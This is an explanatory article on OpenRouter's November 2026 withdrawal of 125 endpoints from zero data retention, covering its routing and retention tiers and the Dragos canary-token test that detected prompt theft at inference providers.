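# OpenRouter's removal of 125 AI endpoints from zero data retention in November 2026

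## How OpenRouter works and what zero data retention promises

OpenRouter passes requests from programs to AI models that other companies run. A developer opens one account, buys credits, writes code for one interface and names a model in each request. OpenRouter picks a company that runs that model, sends it the request and returns the answer. The developer can therefore use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek without opening an account with each firm or writing code for each firm's interface.

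A service of this kind is called a router. The companies that run the models are called inference providers, or providers for short ("inference" means running a trained model to get an answer). The prompt is the text, files and instructions that a customer sends. One provider may offer dozens of models, and many providers may offer the same model, so OpenRouter tracks data policies by endpoint, which is one provider's offer of one model. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) explains that a request for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash goes to one of about 20 companies, most of them obscure.

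In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) said it handled more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day for over 10 million developers and companies. At the start of September it advertised more than 80 providers and 500 models. By 23 November it had more than 600 models, according to *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026). According to Chinese headlines on DoNews' news page *OpenRouter*, the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion and completed the purchase in November. Another headline there, from 1 November, gives worldwide usage as 188 trillion tokens in one week and attributes the count to OpenRouter. If the count actually covers OpenRouter's own traffic, its daily volume had more than doubled since August.

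Some of this traffic is confidential, so OpenRouter lets customers turn on a flag that limits their requests to endpoints it lists as zero data retention (ZDR). ZDR is a provider's promise not to routinely store prompts or responses after processing a request. On 19 November 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), written for the security company Dragos, reported that some providers had leaked prompts or ignored the flag. On 22 November, OpenRouter removed 125 endpoints from the ZDR list, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

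### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to find a bug, and the assistant puts a whole configuration file into the prompt, database password included. The password then travels like this:

1. The assistant sends the request to OpenRouter over an encrypted connection. The assistant's maker may keep a log of its own. Another company can also sit in front of the router: since 16 November 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models, has sent its users' language-model requests through OpenRouter, as Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*, announced.
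2. OpenRouter decrypts the request, because it has to read which model and which settings the customer wants. It strikes out the endpoints that the settings exclude and chooses among the rest by price, speed or whatever else the customer has specified. Then it sends the prompt on over a new encrypted connection. A copy can stay behind if the customer has turned on logging.
3. The provider decrypts the text again and feeds it to the model. A copy can remain in a request log, in a cache, in a store for abuse checks or in the records of a security scanner.
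4. Some providers do not run the model themselves. They pass the request to another company, which has its own logs and caches, and whose name the customer may never see.
5. The answer comes back along the same path, and every company on it can copy the answer too.

Each company or server on this path is a hop. Encryption protects the text from eavesdroppers between hops, but each hop can ordinarily read it, because a router has to read a request to route it and a model has to read it to answer. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the anoni.net community, relays Dragos's point that requests often take more than one hop and that every hop can see the entire prompt and response.

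A chat or coding assistant also usually resends the earlier conversation with each new message, so it sends the password again each time. When a provider goes down, OpenRouter falls back to another, a feature it advertises for reliability. If the first provider received the prompt before it failed, two companies have then received the password.

### Not training, not storing, not passing on

People often confuse three promises that a provider can make about a prompt: not to train future models on it, not to store it, and not to share it with anyone else.

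OpenRouter points out in its documentation that a provider that stores nothing has nothing to train on later. But a provider can keep every prompt for months, to look for abuse or to meet a legal duty, and never train on any of them. OpenRouter's *Providers*, a list of 67 companies from 1 May 2026, labelled 63 of them "No training" and only 40 "ZDR". OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the Chinese laboratory MiniMax were among the 23 labelled "No training" but not "ZDR". (These labels describe a provider's defaults, and a single endpoint can have different terms.) A customer who only switches off training in the account settings therefore excludes very few companies and can still reach many that keep prompts.

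No label in that list covered passing prompts on. A provider that keeps no copy but forwards every request to a partner arguably honours the wording of a ZDR promise, whatever the partner does with the text. OpenRouter's filter relies on the policy OpenRouter has recorded for an endpoint, so it misses any forwarding that the recorded policy doesn't account for. In its announcement of 22 November, OpenRouter said it was still working on technical checks for providers that might be forwarding requests and responses to third parties.

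ZDR also does not specify who may look at a prompt while a provider is processing it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) includes a separate commitment that staff cannot review the content. Such terms do not stop an intruder inside a provider's systems, who can copy requests as they arrive even if the provider saves nothing.

### The policy tiers

OpenRouter sorts endpoints into three tiers.

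| Tier | What the provider may store | Training on it | Open to requests with ZDR on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention (ZDR) | Nothing as a matter of routine after processing | No | Yes |
| Safety Retention | Prompts and responses from any request, only to prevent abuse | No | If the customer's settings allow it |
| Other providers | Data, for the period OpenRouter lists | Possible where OpenRouter marks it | No |

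Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps data from business customers of its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. A listed retention period might be similar.

OpenRouter states that its Safety Retention tier limits the reason a provider may store prompts but does not require anyone to flag a request first, so providers may also save prompts that nobody found suspicious. Some providers store less than the tier permits. For its models on the cloud platform Vertex, Google keeps nothing by default but may hold prompts for up to 90 days if its safety classifiers flag them.

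Even the strictest tier has one exception. OpenRouter has announced that it will screen all requests in transit, including ZDR traffic, for child sexual abuse material. It may keep flagged content for human review, reports to the authorities and preservation where the law requires it. It says it will not use the screening as a basis for general retention or training.

OpenRouter does not count in-memory caching as data retention. Many providers keep the repeated part of a prompt in memory so that the model doesn't have to process it again with each message, which makes long conversations much cheaper. An endpoint that does this can stay on the ZDR list, so zero data retention has always allowed some prompt text to remain in memory after the response is sent.

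Most of this was in force by 22 November 2026, but some of it was only weeks old. In June, OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* still defined ZDR as a provider not storing data for any period of time, with no Safety Retention tier and no exception for abuse material. By 20 November the definition had become "no routine storage". Google's requirement started on 18 October. The screening notice, dated 27 October, describes a planned change, and OpenRouter was still writing about the screening in the future tense on 5 December, so it may not have been running when OpenRouter took the 125 endpoints off the list.

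Dragos sent its test prompts from July to November, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). The test therefore began within weeks of the stricter June wording and ended under the looser November wording, so judging an incident depends on when it happened. A provider that kept a flagged prompt for abuse checks would have broken the June definition. Under the November rules, a provider could do this on a Safety Retention endpoint if the customer's settings let the request go there.

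### How OpenRouter applies the ZDR flag

When ZDR is on, OpenRouter routes each request only to endpoints for the requested model that have an eligible policy. If there are none, the model is unavailable to the customer.

Customers can turn on ZDR in three places. The account's privacy settings apply it to all the account's requests. A guardrail, a set of rules that an organisation attaches to particular access keys or members, applies it to requests made with those keys or by those members. A program can also set `provider.zdr` to true in a single request. The filter applies if any of these settings is on, so sending `zdr: false` in a request does not override the account's rule.

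Since May 2026 the account and guardrail settings have had separate ZDR switches for different groups of models, a change that OpenRouter logged on 8 May. In June there were four groups, and the switches did the following, according to OpenRouter:

- The Anthropic switch removed Anthropic's own endpoints but left the same company's models available through Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex.
- The OpenAI switch removed OpenAI's own endpoints and left Microsoft's Azure.
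- The Google switch removed the AI Studio endpoints and left Vertex.
- A last switch, for "non-frontier" models, removed every other endpoint without a ZDR policy.

By November the number of groups had grown to five. A company can use these groups to require ZDR for open models from little-known hosts while still using the big laboratories directly, under whatever terms those laboratories set.

Google's change in October disrupted this arrangement because Vertex was the route that the Google switch still allowed. OpenRouter responded by adding a setting with two options, "ZDR only" and "Allow Safety Retention", which customers set once for Google models and once for all others. A guardrail can be stricter than the account's setting but not more lenient. By default, enterprise accounts get "ZDR only", while requests from all other accounts can go to Safety Retention endpoints.

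Because of that default, a self-serve customer who sets `zdr: true` and changes nothing else can have a prompt sent to an endpoint whose provider may store it. OpenRouter documents this, but it is not obvious from the flag's name. The public list of ZDR-eligible endpoints, which programs can download, also includes the Safety Retention endpoints, so a provider may store prompts even if its endpoint is on the list.

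The flag governs only the choice of provider. If the coding assistant in the example also runs a web search through one of OpenRouter's tools, the search company's retention terms apply to the data it receives. The one exception is the search engine Firecrawl, which OpenRouter blocks in its web search and web fetch tools when ZDR is on in the account or a guardrail.

OpenRouter also says on its provider logging page that it has no routing rules based on providers' retention policies. The ZDR filter is such a rule, so the sentence is presumably left over from an earlier version of the page.

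### Where the labels came from

This kind of filter depends on accurate labels. OpenRouter says it worked with providers to understand their policies, recorded the terms for each endpoint, and in some cases negotiated agreements stricter than a provider's usual terms. Where it could not establish a clear policy, it assumed that the endpoint both retained prompts and trained on them, and labeled it accordingly.

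The cautious rule applies when a provider has not stated a clear policy. It does not catch a provider whose servers depart from its stated policy, or one that has misunderstood its own systems. Catching those cases requires testing, and OpenRouter's documentation from before the announcement describes policies and agreements but no tests. On 22 November, OpenRouter wrote that it was adapting the Dragos method to run such tests on an ongoing basis.

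OpenRouter customers can connect a private endpoint, which is a model they run in their own account with a provider, and declare that it has zero data retention. OpenRouter routes requests based on that declaration and says it does not independently verify how the provider behaves. Without a declaration, OpenRouter treats the private endpoint as retaining data.

### What OpenRouter itself keeps

Prompts and responses also pass through OpenRouter, which says it does not store their text by default. Customers can opt in to storage in two ways. One setting saves prompts and responses in the customer's own logs for debugging. An organisation's administrators can read all of these logs, while members can read only their own. OpenRouter says it does not access or use this data. The other setting lets OpenRouter use the text to improve its product, in exchange for a 1% discount on all model usage.

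The exceptions are the screening for abuse material and Safety Retention. For requests to endpoints in the Safety Retention tier, OpenRouter reserves the right for both itself and the provider to store prompts and responses, but only to prevent abuse. Customers who keep the self-serve default accept that both may do so.

OpenRouter also takes a small sample of prompts and has a model sort them into categories for its public rankings. If a customer has not opted in to product use, OpenRouter stores the category without linking it to the account and does the sorting with a model that has a zero data retention policy. The sampled prompt is still sent to an additional model that the customer did not request.

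OpenRouter keeps metadata for every request, such as the number of tokens and the response time. This metadata excludes the content. Customers cannot have these records deleted. OpenRouter told them in June 2026 that it did not support deletion requests for activity logs and had no plans to.

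## What OpenRouter announced on 22 November 2026

On Sunday 22 November 2026, three days after Dragos published its test results, OpenRouter posted a short notice on its blog. OpenRouter wrote that it had dropped three providers from its platform, removed 125 endpoints from ZDR eligibility, and notified all potentially affected customers. It added that the findings did not show any breach of OpenRouter itself.

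These statements are OpenRouter's account of its own conduct. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) and Constantin's article both attribute them to the company, and neither includes an independent count.

OpenRouter claimed only that these particular findings did not show a break-in, but some retellings went further. 杨 (2026), in *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格*, stated flatly that nobody had broken into the platform. Dragos was looking for people who used planted secrets, not auditing OpenRouter's servers. Still, the pattern of thefts gives OpenRouter's claim some support. According to The Hacker News, Dragos had sent each key stolen in the largest breach in exactly one request to one provider. A thief inside the router would presumably have also taken keys bound for many other providers.

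### From the Dragos report to early December

- 19 November: Dragos published Moore's report. It edited the page the next day.
- 21 November: By this date OpenRouter had emailed customers that third parties might have read their MiniMax prompts and outputs, and had withdrawn the ZDR label there. The report comes from 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, which went online shortly after 3 a.m. on 22 November in Korea, when it was still the 21st in Europe and America. Some customers therefore seem to have heard before the public did.
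- 22 November: OpenRouter posted its announcement, with links to notices from the providers Novita, Phala and Together. It promised to keep the list of notices up to date.
- 23 November: 杨 named a fourth provider with a public notice, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models.
- 24 November: MiniMax published its own explanation.
- 26 November: The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Dragos had identified MiniMax as a company that exposed users' data. Dragos's original report had described a Chinese AI laboratory without naming it.
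- 1 December: OpenRouter had still not named the three providers it dropped, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*.
- 5 December: The anoni.net community published that article. It mentions no endpoint that had regained ZDR eligibility.

OpenRouter did not say when it first learned of the problems. It wrote that it had been working closely with the researchers and the providers, so it may have known of some findings before 19 November.

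### What the number 125 counts

OpenRouter wrote that the 125 removals included providers the researchers had flagged, plus additional endpoints it removed as a precaution. It did not claim that all 125 endpoints had broken their promise of zero data retention. It did not say how many removals were precautionary, so they could be a handful or most of the total.

Even the first group probably includes endpoints that Dragos did not catch leaking. OpenRouter described that group by provider. Constantin paraphrased this slightly differently, writing that the researchers flagged some of the endpoints. If Dragos saw a leak through one of a provider's models, OpenRouter may well have delisted all of that provider's models, which would be sensible because the same servers and staff often run all of them.

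OpenRouter said that some providers had suffered a compromise of their data and that others had shown signs of not upholding their data policies. A provider on Dragos's list may therefore have fully complied with its zero data retention policy and still had a security breach.

More than 125 endpoints could have a problem. A planted secret exposes a reader only if the reader uses it, so this kind of test would not detect a provider that saved every prompt but never opened a link or tried a key.

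OpenRouter has stopped accepting these providers' terms as grounds for sending them zero data retention (ZDR) traffic. A provider's terms may be unchanged since 18 November, so 杨 isn't quite right to interpret the removals to mean that these endpoints no longer come with a promise not to keep users' data.

OpenRouter dropped three of its more than 80 providers, or fewer than 4%. It did not say how many ZDR endpoints it had before the removals, so the announcement is not enough to calculate what share of them it removed. OpenRouter also did not say whether the 125 include the three dropped providers' endpoints, which would have disappeared from the list anyway.

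### Three dropped providers and three breached ones

Dragos reported that intruders had stolen data from at least three providers, and OpenRouter dropped three providers. The body of The Hacker News's article reports these two facts separately and never says that the companies are the same. Readers will still naturally assume that they are, and some of the coverage encourages this. The article's summary line, for example, says that attackers stole prompts from three providers, "prompting" OpenRouter's removals.

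No published evidence shows that the providers Dragos found breached are the ones OpenRouter dropped. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named the providers, so outsiders can't compare the two lists. The lists might differ because OpenRouter relied on its own investigations, which may have found other problems. Dragos also reported several problems that involved no break-in, including resellers who logged customers' requests and a router that quietly forwarded traffic, and OpenRouter could have dropped a provider for something similar. It might also have kept a breached provider that fixed the flaw and cooperated. The lists may still be identical or partly overlap.

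OpenRouter links to notices that Novita, Phala and Together each published about an incident. It did not say whether it had dropped any of these companies or which of them, if any, had lost ZDR eligibility.

### What a removal does to requests

Losing ZDR eligibility is much milder than leaving the platform. An invented example makes the difference easier to see.

Suppose five providers each offer the same model through one endpoint, labelled A to E. At first A, B and C have ZDR status, while D and E may store prompts under ordinary terms. OpenRouter then removes ZDR status from A and B. The customer has set no other restrictions.

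| Situation | Endpoints available with the ZDR flag off | Endpoints available with the ZDR flag on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the removals | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C |
| A and B lose eligibility | A, B, C, D, E | C |
| C then has an outage | A, B, D, E | None |
| C recovers but loses eligibility too | A, B, C, D, E | None |

With the flag off, nothing changes when A and B lose eligibility. If A is the cheapest of the five, OpenRouter may keep sending it much of the traffic, even if A is an endpoint that Dragos caught leaking. The removals protect only customers who had asked for ZDR. To keep everyone's requests away from A, OpenRouter has to drop A's provider altogether, as it did with three companies.

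With the flag on, only C is left. The customer pays C's price, gets C's speed, and loses the two backups OpenRouter could have used in an outage. All ZDR traffic for this model now goes to C, so C's honesty and security matter more than before.

Once C is gone as well, a request with the ZDR flag on fails, and the router should not silently fall back to D. OpenRouter returns a "not found" error when a customer's list of allowed providers leaves no provider to run a model, and an empty ZDR list presumably produces a similar error. The customer can wait, choose another model, or turn the flag off. Turning it off restores service immediately, but also allows requests to go to A, B and everything else the flag excluded.

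If D belonged to the Safety Retention tier, a self-serve customer's request with the flag on could still go to D after A, B and C had all lost eligibility, provided the customer had kept the default settings. The same request from an enterprise customer with default settings would fail.

Some businesses use OpenRouter only with ZDR endpoints. Netlify's *AI Gateway adds OpenRouter support for more AI model choice* (2026) announced on 6 August that the web-hosting company would allow requests through OpenRouter only to providers with a ZDR policy. It told users that their prompts and outputs were therefore never stored or used for training. If Netlify was still applying that rule in November, its users lost access through OpenRouter to all 125 endpoints and to any model left without a ZDR endpoint.

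An inaccurate label can also mislead Netlify's users, because they rely on Netlify's description, Netlify relies on OpenRouter's label, and OpenRouter relied on what the provider had told it. A removal corrects the label only for future requests and does not retrieve prompts that somebody copied in August. For those prompts, the useful step is notifying customers, which OpenRouter wrote that it had done. The warning would have reached people who use OpenRouter through another company's product only if that company passed it on.

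### Testing, network checks and the way back onto the list

OpenRouter described three pieces of work as under way, without a completion date for any of them.

OpenRouter's own version of the Dragos test will be slow to give results. 송 reports that someone or something opened the test links in the MiniMax case between 40 and 130 hours after the researchers sent them. A test that cleared a provider after one day would have missed that. OpenRouter will have to leave its planted secrets in place for weeks and keep adding new ones. A provider that learns to recognise the test prompts could also treat them differently from customers' traffic.

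OpenRouter has not explained how it will check network paths for forwarding to third parties. Tracing a connection from outside can identify machines on the way to the server that answers, and Dragos used route tracing to find several hundred systems it could not identify. But an outside trace ordinarily stops at that server. If the provider then sends the prompt to a partner over a separate connection, OpenRouter would need the provider's cooperation to detect this, or some indirect sign, such as the partner opening a planted link.

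Finally, OpenRouter requires "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores eligibility to any endpoint it removed in this review. It did not define "appropriate". That might mean a signed letter from the provider, several months of clean tests, or an outside audit, which would give customers very different grounds for confidence. 杨 writes that providers must submit proof of compliance, which is more specific than anything OpenRouter promised.

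The requirement also applies only to the removed endpoints. OpenRouter did not write that the endpoints still on the list had passed a new check, or that providers applying for ZDR status for the first time would have to pass one. On 23 November, a customer could therefore know that OpenRouter had seen no reason to remove an endpoint still on the list, but not whether anyone had tested it.

### What OpenRouter has not disclosed

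The announcement leaves out most of what a customer would need to judge their own exposure. OpenRouter did not publish:

- the names of the three dropped providers, or the reason for dropping each one;
- the list of the 125 endpoints, or which of them it removed only as a precaution;
- how many customers it notified, and how many requests they had sent to the affected endpoints;
- the period during which those requests were at risk.

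The names were still missing on 1 December. Constantin, 杨 and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* later repeated the figure of 125 and the statement about notified customers, but none of them listed the endpoints or gave a number of customers. The details released since 22 November came from two providers, Atlas Cloud and MiniMax, in their own notices. OpenRouter acknowledged that some affected providers had posted nothing, and wrote that it had notified their users anyway.

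Some of the removed endpoints may be identifiable without OpenRouter's help. OpenRouter updates its downloadable ZDR list automatically, so anyone who saved a copy before the removals could compare it with one from after 22 November to see which endpoints had gone. Some of those might have left because a provider retired a model or changed its terms, and the comparison could not separate the flagged endpoints from the precautionary ones. Old copies of the provider list might similarly narrow down which three companies were dropped. Neither comparison would show whether anyone had read a customer's prompts.

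## How the Dragos test with planted secrets worked

A canary token is a planted secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it raises an alarm. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer and the creator of the popular security-testing toolkit Metasploit, planted such tokens in AI prompts. From July to November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own web link and a set of credentials, and the team monitored every system where someone could try them.

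Dragos published its results on 19 November, so they cover about 20 weeks at most. Over that period, the test averaged roughly 14,000 prompts a day, or ten a minute. iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026) reports nearly two million secrets, but Moore's own summary gives that figure as the number of prompts. Each prompt contained several secrets, so the number of secrets must be higher.

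Outsiders can't look inside a provider's servers to check that it deleted a prompt, so they can only notice when someone acts on what the prompt contained.

### Tracing a used key to one prompt

One invented prompt, number 48,213, illustrates how the tracing works. It contains a key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Such a key lets a program log in to a customer's account.

1. The team creates the key. It is real and it works, but it opens an empty account in which AWS logs every action.
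2. The team puts the key in prompt 48,213 and sends that prompt once, to one provider. It records the time, the model, the router and the privacy setting.
3. Nobody on the team uses the key again.
4. Five hours later, the AWS log shows that someone has logged in with the key. It gives the time, the internet address and the commands.
5. The team looks up the key in its records and finds prompt 48,213.

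The team now knows which prompt leaked, which provider received it, and that someone had a copy within five hours. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos could link each attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

This works because the team sent each secret only once. If it had sent the same key to ten providers, any of the ten could have been responsible for a login with that key.

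*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes a key that the team sent on 21 October. Someone first used it the next day, and it was still in use three weeks later. Someone must have copied the key after the team sent it and before the first login. The later logins do not narrow that range, and they may have come from somebody who bought the key.

### The kinds of secret

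Moore's team used several kinds of bait, because a thief who wants cloud accounts may ignore a web link and a link scanner will ignore a password. The table combines the lists from KBY Technologies, Faisal and iMagazine. SSH is a standard way to log in to a remote computer, and a Git repository stores program code.

| Secret | What sets off the alarm | What it is good at catching | Innocent explanations |
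|---|---|---|---|
| AWS key | Any request to AWS with the key | Thieves looking for cloud accounts | A security scanner testing whether the key works |
| SSH password | A login attempt with that exact password | People trying passwords, even by hand | Very few |
| Web link | A request for the page | Anyone or anything that opens links | Security scanners, link previews, a model's browsing tool |
| Hostname | A lookup of the name in the internet's address system | Programs that look up a name without connecting | Automatic scanners |
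| Link to a private Git repository | An attempt to download the code | Anyone looking for source code | A coding agent trying to follow the prompt |

A planted link is the bait most likely to be triggered, but a visit to it is also the most ambiguous signal. Opening a link takes no skill and breaks no law, so many systems do it automatically. Few people or programs will try a stranger's password, so a login attempt is rarer but much harder to explain as innocent.

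### What a hit proves

The secret half of an AWS key is 40 characters long, so nobody will guess it. If someone uses it, they or whoever supplied it had access to text that contained it.

Dragos keeps a copy of each planted secret, and every hop receives one with the prompt, although KBY Technologies writes that such a secret exists in exactly one place. A break-in at Dragos would therefore produce false alarms. One way to test for this is to create extra secrets and never send them. If only the sent ones set off alarms, the leak is probably not at Dragos. Faisal and iMagazine do not mention such a control group, but all the keys stolen in the largest breach had gone to one provider, which is evidence against a break-in at either Dragos or OpenRouter.

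Some security scanners try the keys they find, so a used key does not by itself prove bad intent. The user's next actions usually show whether the intent was bad. KBY Technologies reports that in the Dragos case, the users listed stored files, searched for more passwords and tried to add their own accounts. A scanner that only checks whether a key works would have stopped after the first login.

An opened link proves less. If a link is visited seconds after the request, the model may have used a browsing tool to read the page, which is compatible with zero data retention. A visit two days later means that somebody still had the link. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a US provider opened one link more than two months after a single request to its search endpoint. Search services routinely open links, so an immediate visit would have been unremarkable, but the late visit shows that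 at least the link was still stored somewhere.

The link may have been stored without the rest of the prompt. MiniMax, for example, says that visits resulted from security software copying links into a log. Dragos has one stronger piece of evidence, from a Chinese AI laboratory. It had told the provider only the first eight characters of a link, but the complete link then appeared in a workplace chat, 24 days after the original request. KBY Technologies concludes that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt, although a log containing only links would have been enough.

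If someone opens the link and also tries the password in the same prompt, a log of links can't be the whole explanation. Attempts to download a private repository are weaker evidence, because the repository's address is a link that such a log could also contain.

The address in a log also identifies the machine that used a secret, which need not be the machine that stole it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a separate experiment that recorded both the theft and the use of keys. Decoy computers offered fake configuration files containing canary AWS keys. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys, and within ten seconds someone was trying them on Amazon's AI service. On 3 September, an attempt to use canary keys came from a machine that had never contacted any of the decoys. Dragos saw only the use of its secrets, so it has to infer who took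 them and where.

### Which hop leaked

Dragos's records show which provider it sent a prompt to, but that provider may have passed the prompt on. Radar Digital's *OpenRouter removes ZDR badge from 125 endpoints after leaks* (2026) reports that Novita's routing sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service when they should have stayed on Novita's servers. If someone at MiniMax opened a link from one of those prompts, Dragos's records would list Novita.

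Comparing paths can narrow this down. Suppose secrets leak whenever a prompt goes to host P, directly or through a router, but never when the same router sends prompts to host Q. The router is then probably not the source, but P or any company to which P forwards requests could be. In the Dragos test, prompts for the Chinese laboratory's models led to visits from the same link-opening system even when US companies hosted the models, so the laboratory was the common factor.

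The same reasoning leaves some doubt about another of Dragos's findings. KBY Technologies reports that someone used two providers' secrets together from one rented server, and that one attacker therefore appears to have broken into both. That is the natural explanation, but a break-in at a subcontractor that both providers used would look the same from outside.

To find hidden hops, Dragos built what Moore calls "something like traceroute for AI inference". Traceroute is an old network tool that makes each machine along a connection send back an error, which reveals the machine's address. The AI version has two parts:

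- Each request includes the address of an image on a Dragos server. Any system that fetches the image reveals its own internet address and the time.
- Some requests contain small mistakes. When a provider rejects one, each router on the way back wraps the error in a message of its own, and the layers reveal the chain.

The second technique can reveal companies behind the first server that answers, where an ordinary network trace would stop. A company can still stay hidden if it forwards the text, never fetches the image and replaces error messages with its own.

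Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. A single unidentified system could account for many of those routes, and it could be harmless, such as a server that a known provider rents under another name.

Faulty requests can help locate a leak inside a provider. In the largest breach, some stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies adds that a retention setting could not have protected the keys in that case. That is probably correct, but the attacker might instead have read the rejected requests from the provider's error log, and then storing less would have helped.

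### What silence can show

Most of the two million prompts presumably produced no alarm, and a customer would like to know how reassuring that is.

Let r be the chance that someone reads and uses a given canary. If the canaries are independent, the chance that no one uses any of n canaries is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose r is 1 in 10,000. The chance of catching the provider depends heavily on how many canaries it receives:

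| Canaries sent to the provider | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 20,000 | 86% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

The total of two million prompts is a poor guide to how thoroughly Dragos tested any one provider or route. Split equally among 100 providers, the prompts would come to 20,000 each, enough for an 86% chance of catching a provider with this leak rate. Split equally among 2,000 routes, they would come to only 1,000 each, and the test would miss a route with the same leak rate nine times out of ten.

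The same formula also gives an upper limit on r when a test triggers no alarms. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the limit is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If 20,000 canaries trigger no alarm, r is below about 3/20,000, or 1 in 6,700, with 95% confidence.

The 95% means a provider with a leak rate at that limit would still pass the test 5% of the time. If 80 providers all leaked at that rate, about four would pass by chance.

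More importantly, r is the share of prompts that a provider stores multiplied by the chance that someone uses a secret from a stored prompt. If someone uses one in every 1,000 stored secrets, an upper limit of 0.015% on r means the provider could still have stored up to 15% of prompts. If someone uses only one in 10,000, the provider could have stored every prompt and still passed. If nobody uses the stored secrets, no number of canaries will detect the storage.

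The same arithmetic applies to OpenRouter's plan to run similar tests. To bring the limit on r down to 1 in 10,000 for one endpoint, OpenRouter would need to send 30,000 prompts without an alarm. Doing this for all 125 removed endpoints would take 3.75 million prompts, nearly twice as many as Dragos sent.

### Why short bursts change the calculation

These formulas assume that canaries are stolen independently of one another, which wasn't true in the largest breach. Attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. If they stole one prompt, they almost certainly stole the one sent a minute later too, so those 200 thefts are closer to a handful of independent events.

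Suppose a thief has access to a provider for a single period of 14.4 minutes in 100 days, and steals and uses everything that arrives. That is 1/10,000 of the time. The researchers send 20,000 canaries, so the basic formula gives an 86% chance of a hit. The real chance depends on their schedule:

| When the researchers send the 20,000 canaries | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| Evenly, one every 7.2 minutes | 100% |
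| At independent random times | 86% |
| In 100 instant batches, at the same time each day | 1% |
| All within a single hour | 0.05% |

Every row has the same number of canaries and the same average leak rate. Batches do badly because all the canaries in a batch succeed or fail together. With daily batches, the test amounts to 100 trials, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/100 instead of 3/20,000. Finding no leaks would then be compatible with about three days of total theft. Even this limit assumes that the days are independent, which is doubtful when an intruder may stay for a week.

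Dragos sent prompts during the October windows, so its schedule was good enough to catch that theft. A test that ended on 1 October would have missed it, no matter how many prompts it included.

### What Dragos has not published

Dragos withheld the names of the breached providers, the Chinese laboratory, and the marketplace where resellers read prompts. It also did not name the providers that produced no alarm, so customers can't use the test to find a safer provider.

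Calculating a limit for any provider would require knowing how many canaries it received and when they were sent. Faisal, iMagazine and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* all give the total as about two million, but none breaks it down by provider or describes the schedule. Dragos reported that the laboratory's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The missing count hardly matters at so high a rate, but it is essential for a provider with no hits.

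Dragos also has a commercial interest in alarming results, because it sells threat detection, incident response and software supply chain security. The full title of Moore's post tells readers that their AI supply chain "needs canaries". But OpenRouter dropped providers after its own investigations, and Novita, Phala and Together have each publicly acknowledged an incident, so the evidence of serious problems no longer comes only from Dragos. Its claims about who the attackers were and where they were inside a provider's systems still rest largely on logs that only Dragos holds.

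## What the Dragos test found at hosting companies and resellers

Intruders stole Dragos's test prompts from at least three inference providers. Dragos dates the earliest break-in to mid-July, and the three companies learned of their break-ins only when Dragos told them. Other prompts leaked without a break-in, because sellers on a reseller marketplace, where each request goes to the cheapest offer, read what customers sent them.

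The trouble started by mid-July at the latest, and may have started earlier. Dragos sent its first test prompts in July, so it could not have detected an intruder before then, even if the intruder had been inside a provider since the spring.

### The late October theft

In the largest case, the late October theft, an intruder took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. The Hacker News reports that the thief tried some of the keys within hours.

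It isn't clear whether the windows reflect the attacker's schedule or Dragos's. Cornelißen describes periods in which the attacker copied all requests, which suggests that the copying stopped in between. But Dragos may have tested this provider in bursts. If it had spread its two million prompts evenly over 100 providers and 20 weeks, each provider would have received about 143 a day, and 200 prompts would have taken around 34 hours, which is too long to be a short window. If Dragos did test in bursts, the attacker could have been copying requests around the clock for days, and Dragos would have seen it only while it was sending prompts.

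The thief's next steps show what a working key could have cost a real customer. Using the stolen keys, the thief:

- listed the account's S3 buckets, where AWS customers store files;
- searched Secrets Manager and Parameter Store, where they keep passwords and other keys;
- tried to switch on AI models in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running them, and to create separate keys for that service;
- tried to add new users to the account.

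A new user can keep working after the account's owner cancels the stolen key. A thief with access to Bedrock can run expensive models at the owner's cost or sell that access to others.

The bait keys turned up in tens of thousands of AWS calls, but there were fewer thefts than calls because a single stolen key can be used many times. If 200 keys produced 20,000 calls, that would be an average of 100 per key, which a script can make quickly. AWS stores secrets separately in each region, so checking two services in 15 regions takes 30 calls.

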